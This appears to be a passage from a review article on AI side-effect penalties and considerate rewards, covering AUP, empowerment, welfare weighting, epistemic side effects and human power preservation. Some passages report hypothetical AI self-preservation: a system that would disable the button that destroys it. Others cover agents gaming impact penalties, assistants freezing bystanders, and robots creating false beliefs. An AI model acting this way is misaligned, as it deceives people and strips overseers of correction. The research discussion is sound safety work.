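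Turner's point about correction can still be used to defend AUP if the robot stays in the kitchen and takes requests, because the short cook can then ask it to pass the salt. But if the robot has left, or works only for its owner, its long arms don't help the next cook. Turner agreed in the interview that AUP's usefulness depends on people being able to redirect the agent.

The considerate reward has the opposite weakness, since it may not penalize an agent for gaining power over others. If a robot gains control of every lock in a building but leaves all the doors open for now, everyone can still cook dinner. Their value functions needn't change, although they now depend on the robot to keep the doors open. AUP would penalize this gain in ability if its auxiliary goals captured it. The Toronto group's two-phase setup can't represent the danger that the robot will lock the doors later, because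 the acting agent does nothing after it finishes.

In 2020 Turner also pointed out that AUP could fail in very capable agents, because such an agent might greatly increase its power to pursue its main goal without changing its measured ability to achieve the auxiliary ones. For example, it could build a machine that restrains it whenever it starts pursuing an auxiliary goal. By the time of the AXRP interview, Turner was less excited about using AUP on powerful systems. Even if the penalty worked, competing companies would be tempted to weaken it a little to get more out of their systems. The penalty also would not guarantee that training produces an agent that pursues the objective it was given. Turner thought AUP could help keep an off-switch usable but would do little against manipulation. Turner would not call a capable AUP agent corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it.

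Turner later rejected the assumption that a reward function specifies a trained agent's goal, arguing that rewards only shape what the agent learns. The same objection applies to the considerate reward, because an agent trained on it may learn to leave the pan clean without caring about the next cook.

AUP has remained in use as one safeguard among several. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first circulated in 2025, combines five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large impacts, and doing the task. The fourth is a version of AUP for agents that are uncertain about the state of the world. The proposal doesn't rely on AUP alone to make the agent corrigible, because deference and the off-switch have their own, higher-ranking objectives.

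### Rescues and bystanders

Later experiments have tested what happens to other people when an agent ignores their abilities. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases its experiment on a Chinese story about Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent has to cross a grid where a person is trapped in a vat. It can smash vats along the way, but it earns reward only for reaching its goal quickly.

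The researchers added a penalty modeled on AUP, except that it counted only losses. It penalized actions that left the agent less able to achieve random auxiliary goals than doing nothing would. With this penalty, the agent rescued the person in 0.3% of episodes. When they also added an empathy term, which estimates how each action changes the person's situation, the rate rose to 99.8%.

The agent without either term had a rescue rate of 98.7%, but only because the vat stood on its shortcut. In another layout, where a rescue required a detour, neither this agent nor the one with only the penalty ever rescued anyone. The penalty stopped the agent from breaking things, including the vat, which it should have broken. Adding the empathy term again raised the rate to 99.8%.

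The person was trapped before the agent did anything, so this isn't quite a failure by AUP's own standard. The capped considerate reward wouldn't encourage a rescue either, but the expected-return reward would.

Tong and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method doesn't require knowledge of other people's rewards. Its empathy term instead uses the agent's own value functions to estimate how the agent would fare in the other person's position. That works for vats, which trap the agent as well, but a tall robot that considers how it would fare in the short cook's place may still choose the top shelf.

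Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied harm to a bystander while an assistant is helping someone else. They measured it with *empowerment*, which captures how much an agent's actions influence its future states. Formally, it is the mutual information between the agent's next H actions and the state that follows them:

$$E^{H}(s) = I\big(A_{0:H-1};\, S_H \,\big|\, S_0 = s\big)$$

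If a person is stuck in a corner and ends up in the same place whatever they do, their empowerment is zero. Empowerment can be calculated without knowing what the person wants, but useful and useless options count the same. Krakovna and colleagues note that if an agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, empowerment could stay the same.

Each environment in the study is a 5 × 5 grid with a user, a bystander, an assistant and some movable boxes. The assistant learns either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it, and in both cases its reward ignores the bystander. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of capability, and recorded how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random:

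| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The 96% came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. In the layout that the researchers examined closely, the assistant froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user.

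Most of the other figures are hard to interpret because the paper's definition counts any drop in empowerment, however small. An assistant with no systematic effect could therefore produce a drop in about half of the layouts by chance. The 96% is far above that level and shows that a more powerful assistant can do much more harm if it has the wrong objective.

Yang and colleagues argue that relative reachability and AUP can miss such losses. A bystander may still be able to reach every room, but only when the assistant opens the door. The rooms remain reachable and the assistant keeps all its abilities, even though the bystander's own actions no longer make any difference. The argument is plausible, but they ran neither method. Their procedure for estimating empowerment also has everyone, including the assistant, move at random for three steps, so it detects boxes in the bystander's way but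 not an assistant that would respond to the bystander by shutting the door.

Yang and colleagues also trained the assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of 110 new layouts, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across the 106, the bystander earned significantly more reward and the user significantly less. The sum gives the two people equal weight, as equal caring coefficients would, and Yang and colleagues found no objective way to decide whether equal weight was right. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what actions each of them can take.

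## Whose welfare counts, and how can the agent know it?

The considerate reward leaves the choice of weights to the designer. The basic formula has one caring coefficient for everybody other than the acting agent, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also define a version in which each agent i has its own coefficient αᵢ. When the acting agent reaches a terminal state s′, it receives

$$\alpha_1 \, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

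Each agent i has several possible value functions, and P(Vᵢⱼ) is the probability that the j-th is the right one. The inner sum is therefore agent i's expected return. The outer sum adds these returns across agents, so the number of people affected matters, unlike in the basic formula.

### The garden and the fence

In the paper's example, three agents walk one after another from the same starting point to the same exit, and each step reduces the walker's reward by 1. The shortest path crosses agent 2's garden, and agent 2 loses 20 when anyone takes it. Agent 1, the acting agent, gives a weight of 1 to itself and to agent 3, and a weight of α₂ to agent 2. It walks through the garden if α₂ is 0 and around it if α₂ is 1. If α₂ is 10, it also builds a fence, which reduces its own reward by 50 and keeps agent 3 out.

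Suppose the detour takes d extra steps. Walking around is worthwhile for agent 1 if d is less than 20α₂. (Agent 2's value function has to include the damage that agent 1 has already done, because the reward counts only what others can expect after agent 1 finishes.) The fence then matters only because agent 3 would otherwise take the shortest path. It spares agent 2 a loss of 20 but costs agent 1 50 and agent 3 d steps, so it changes agent 1's total by

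$$20\,\alpha_2 - 50 - d$$

At α₂ = 1 this is −30 − d, so agent 1 doesn't build the fence. At α₂ = 10 it is 150 − d, so agent 1 builds it unless d exceeds 150. For a short detour, the fence becomes worthwhile at a weight a little above 2.5.

If all three agents count equally, the fence isn't justified, because it lowers their combined return by 30 + d. Agent 3 bears part of this loss, even though agent 1 cares about agent 3 as much as about itself. With a detour of five steps, keeping each walker out of the garden raises the combined return by 15, so four walkers would justify the fence even at equal weights.

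### Sums, minimums and votes

A weighted sum allows large gains for some people to outweigh losses for others. The 2021 preprint by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues gives an alternative that considers only the worst-off agent:

$$\min_i \; \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

Unlike the worst-case return, this averages over each agent's possible value functions before taking the minimum. If someone will probably make toast but might roast a turkey, it weights the turkey by its probability instead of treating it as certain.

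The weights in this formula work as intended only if returns are negative. Suppose two agents have returns of −10 and −12. Giving the first a weight of 2 makes its weighted return −20, so the acting agent attends to it. If the returns are 10 and 12, the same weight raises the first to 20, and the acting agent attends to the second instead.

Alamdari and colleagues returned to these choices in their 2024 paper on pluralistic alignment, which restates the 2022 method and adds no experiments. They suggest another possible rule, the *generalized Gini*, which gives larger weights to agents with lower expected returns. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1 for the worst-off, middle and best-off of three roommates. A change that makes the worst-off roommate take one more step and the best-off take two fewer lowers the weighted sum by 1, although it raises the plain sum by 1. Equal weights give the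 plain sum, and putting all the weight on the lowest return gives the worst-off rule.

The 2024 paper says that a well-aligned agent should pursue its goals in ways that contribute to the social welfare of the collective. It also repeats the garden example, in which a "super considerate" agent builds the fence. If welfare means the plain sum, that agent fails the paper's standard. Building the fence can be right only under some other measure of welfare, and the paper doesn't say which.

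The weights can also be used to favor or harm particular people. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that techniques for systematically making fair decisions can also be used to systematically make unfair ones. In the garden example, a weight of zero is enough for agent 1 to trample agent 2's flowers, so harm doesn't require a negative weight.

### Rewards without a common scale

Even a designer who wants to treat everyone equally has to decide what equal weights mean. Doubling the garden owner's loss from 20 to 40 cuts the weight at which the fence becomes worthwhile by about half, but the formula doesn't determine which number is right. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents may gain rewards at very different scales, which they call a classic philosophical problem. The caring coefficients could correct for this, but the researchers concede that suitable values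 may be hard to find.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) explain in *Policy Aggregation* that an agent can't learn the scale of people's rewards by watching them, because doubling all of one person's rewards leaves that person's best policy unchanged. But the doubling can change which policy maximizes the sum of everyone's rewards.

Their solution is to rank policies, as voters rank candidates. For each person, a policy's score is the share of all possible policies that are worse for them, so a policy that is better for someone than 80% of the alternatives scores 0.8, whatever units their rewards have. One rule, based on the Borda count, picks the policy with the highest total score. Another, the max-quantile rule, picks the policy whose lowest score for any person is highest. The three researchers proved that there is always a policy that scores at least 1/e, or about 0.37, for everyone.

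The researchers tested these rules on an inspector who can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. In one set-up, five agents each cared about a different warehouse, and each agent's penalties were multiplied by a random factor. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when all agents get equally close to their own best outcome. It was 0.44 for the policy that maximized the sum of rewards, 0.29 for the one that helped the worst-off, and 0.02 for both ranking rules.

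This comparison assumes that the random factors don't reflect real differences in welfare. If one agent really would suffer ten times as much as another, that difference should count, and the sum includes it while the ranking rules discard it.

The pluralistic alignment paper suggests using such a vote within each group of people to get one value function for the group. However, the voting rules select a policy, and the paper doesn't explain how to get from that policy to the value for each final state that the considerate reward requires.

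### Where the value functions come from

In the 2022 experiments, the researchers gave the acting agent either the next agent's actual value function or a small set of possible ones. The 2021 preprint suggests that a real agent could learn about people from observing its environment over time, from simulations or from crowdsourcing. It also says that the researchers had not tried to obtain a realistic distribution over value functions.

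A wrong distribution can make the agent harmful, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues concede. In the Peanut scenario, an agent that wrongly assumed nobody had an allergy would do no better than the future-task baseline. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose testing the finished policy in many simulated variations of the environment, much as engineers test safety-critical software. This would catch some mistakes, but it would miss this one if none of the simulations included anyone with an allergy.

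In their 2023 paper, Klassen and colleagues suggest *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backward from someone's behavior to the rewards that would explain it. They point out that the agent needs only the average of the possible value functions, not each one. This is true for the expected return, but the worst-case and capped rewards from 2022 require the separate functions. Inverse reinforcement learning also leaves the scale of each person's rewards undetermined, so the agent can learn what two roommates want but not whose wish matters more.

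In *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022) drew on inverse reinforcement learning to design an agent that pursues its own goal while considering another agent. They reported that it did both, in adversarial settings and in settings where it could assist the other agent.

### Empathy as a substitute for knowledge

An agent can also guess what others want from what it wants itself. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, based a learning algorithm on the golden rule. Their agent imagines swapping places with the other agent and uses its own value estimates, Q, to judge how good that would be. It then learns a second set of estimates from the target

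$$\beta\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')\big] + (1-\beta)\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s'_{\text{swap}}, a')$$

where s′ is the next state, s′ with the subscript "swap" is the same state with the two agents' places exchanged, and β is the agent's selfishness. At β = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning.

In one experiment, a robot shared a small room with a cat that moved at random, and either could injure the other in a collision. The robot received a reward of 1 for every step it survived. Selfish robots injured the cat more often, and they survived longer because an injured cat left the room. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without injuring the cat. In another experiment, a robot and a human collected batteries, each worth less to its collector than the one before. The robot shared most equally at β = 0.5, and at β = 0.25 it took less than the human did.

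Like the empathy term in the vat experiment, this method needs no information about other people's rewards. It also avoids the problem of scale, because it measures everyone's welfare in the robot's own units. But it works only if others' rewards are roughly like the robot's. Bussmann and colleagues note that a robot may earn reward for plugging itself into a wall, which would do nothing for a cat. The method also handles only one other agent at a time. The researchers had to program the swap by hand, and they gave the robot the cat's location even when the cat was out of its sight.

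They suggest that the robot use empathy as a first guess when it meets a new kind of agent, and combine it with inverse reinforcement learning. This seems the most sensible use of empathy. The guess is a good one for physical harm, because nearly everything with a body is worse off after a fall.

### Side effects on what people believe

Knowing what people want is still not enough if they can't see everything the agent has done. If a robot moves the plates to another cupboard, someone who saw the move goes straight to them, while someone who didn't looks in the old place first. The kitchen is in the same state for both people, but its value to them differs.

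Klassen and colleagues define an *epistemic side effect* as a change in somebody's knowledge or beliefs that isn't part of the agent's objective. A robot can create false beliefs, as with the plates, or ignorance, for example by changing a password. Even a true belief can do harm. Suppose that during a pandemic, Bob believes that the mall is closed and that it would be safe if it were open. His virtual assistant correctly tells him that it is open, so he goes and gets infected.

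To include such effects, the researchers replace V(s) with a value function V(h, s) that also depends on the person's history h, meaning everything the person has observed and done. The history determines what the person will do next, and the state determines what will come of it. In a terminal state, the robot receives

$$\alpha_1 \, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \gamma\, \alpha_2\, \mathbb{E}_{V\sim P}\big[V(h, s_{t+1})\big]$$

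and before that only the first term. Here h contains whatever the person observed while the robot was working. The reward therefore depends on the whole run, not just on the last step, unless the person saw nothing. A robot working in front of people would have to keep track of what they had seen.

The experiments take place in a kitchen with two cupboards, an oven and a fridge. The person can't see into closed cupboards or watch the robot. Each action reduces the robot's reward by 1, and α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 4.01. Klassen and colleagues compared their reward with one that has no auxiliary reward and one that assumes the person can see everything.

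In experiments A, B and C, the robot uses utensils from the corner cupboard and dishes from the right-hand one, and then has to put them away. It assigns equal probability to the person wanting the dishes or the utensils. The person actually wants the dishes in A and C and the utensils in B. In A and B, the person checks the other cupboard if the item isn't in its original one. In C, the person gives up after one cupboard, but the robot doesn't know this.

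In D, the floor is wet, which the person can't see, and the robot's shortest path would knock over the warning sign. In E, an open cupboard would reveal food to the person but not that it has expired. The table shows how the robot's behavior changes the person's return, and −∞ means that the person could not finish:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward based on history and state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
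| No auxiliary reward | −7 | 0 | −∞ | −10 | −8 |
| Assumes the person sees everything | 0 | −1 | 0 | −10 | −8 |

The robot with the new reward puts everything back where the person expects it, which lowers its own reward by 4. It also takes a two-step detour around the sign and spends one step closing the cupboard. Without an auxiliary reward, the robot leaves everything in the corner cupboard, which is quickest. The robot that assumes the person can see everything uses the right cupboard, where a person who knew about the move could reach things faster. This robot also fails in D and E, presumably because such a person would notice the wet floor and the expired food.

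The perfect scores depend on a good model of the person and a high enough weight. The researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand, and the robot had the wrong one only in C. The mistake did no harm there, because putting things back works however long the person is willing to search. The weight matters because leaving everything in the corner lowers the person's reward by 3.5 on average. At α₂ = 1, the robot would not give up 4 of its own reward to prevent this.

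The reward penalizes false beliefs only if they lower the person's return. A robot that leads a roommate to believe it has cleaned the oven gets no penalty if the roommate never uses the oven. If the reward uses the expected return, the robot could even gain from a deception that left the roommate better off. Klassen and colleagues say that penalizing false beliefs directly would require an explicit model of what people believe. They add that the penalty shouldn't cover every false belief, since parents tell their children about the tooth fairy. Standard logical models of belief fit people poorly because they assume that everyone believes every consequence of their beliefs. The researchers suggest that a language model might predict what people would believe in a given situation.

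### Preserving power without guessing goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, argue that an AI system should keep people able to pursue many possible goals rather than try to determine what they want, because human goals change and behavior doesn't reveal them reliably. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar objective from explicit axioms.

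A goal is a set of states that a person might want to bring about. For each person h and goal g, the system estimates C, the probability that the person would achieve the goal if they pursued it, discounted for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

with ζ above 1, and preferably 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power. If the choice is between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, each goal has a probability of ½ and the power is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0. Unlike empowerment, this measure takes into account that people make mistakes.

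The power of everyone together is

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

where a larger ξ gives more protection to those with little power. Suppose two people have one bit each and ξ is 1. The sum is then ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them loses their only choice, their term alone rises to 1, so the total exceeds 1 however powerful the other becomes. Heitzig and Potham describe this as protecting a person's last binary choice.

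The protection weakens as the number of people grows. If three people have one bit each, two of them can make up for the third's loss by each rising above two bits. The 2026 paper proves that the guarantee holds against gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 others. Protecting one person against gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20.

Because C always lies between 0 and 1, nobody can dominate the total by having very large rewards. But the measure depends on how the designer divides the world into goals, and it can't reflect how much somebody cares about each one, so the garden owner's wish for intact flowers counts no more than any other goal the owner might have had.

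The system still needs a model of how each person would act for every possible goal, including their habits, their mistakes and what they expect others to do. To protect the short cook, it would have to know that the cook can't reach the top shelf. Small errors in this model can change how many options the system should give people. For a person who chooses with rationality β, it should offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. With ζ = 2, that is about 6 options for β = 2 and 19 for β = 3.

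Heitzig and Potham expect such a system to ask for confirmation before irreversible actions and to follow useful social norms. In a simple model where people make mistakes 10% of the time, it asks them to confirm an order once. They also list less welcome behaviors. The system would usually disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another, a side effect that its objective would reward if those beliefs made people's goals easier to achieve.

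They suggest a compromise in which the system gradually learns which goals people actually have and gives those goals more weight. This would reintroduce the distribution over people's goals that the considerate reward requires, but the system could start without one.

The 2025 paper reports one experiment, in a small grid where a locked door separates a person from part of the room. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Only one person was present, so the experiment didn't test the rule for combining people's power. The 2026 paper analyzes simplified situations mathematically and leaves experiments to a companion paper.
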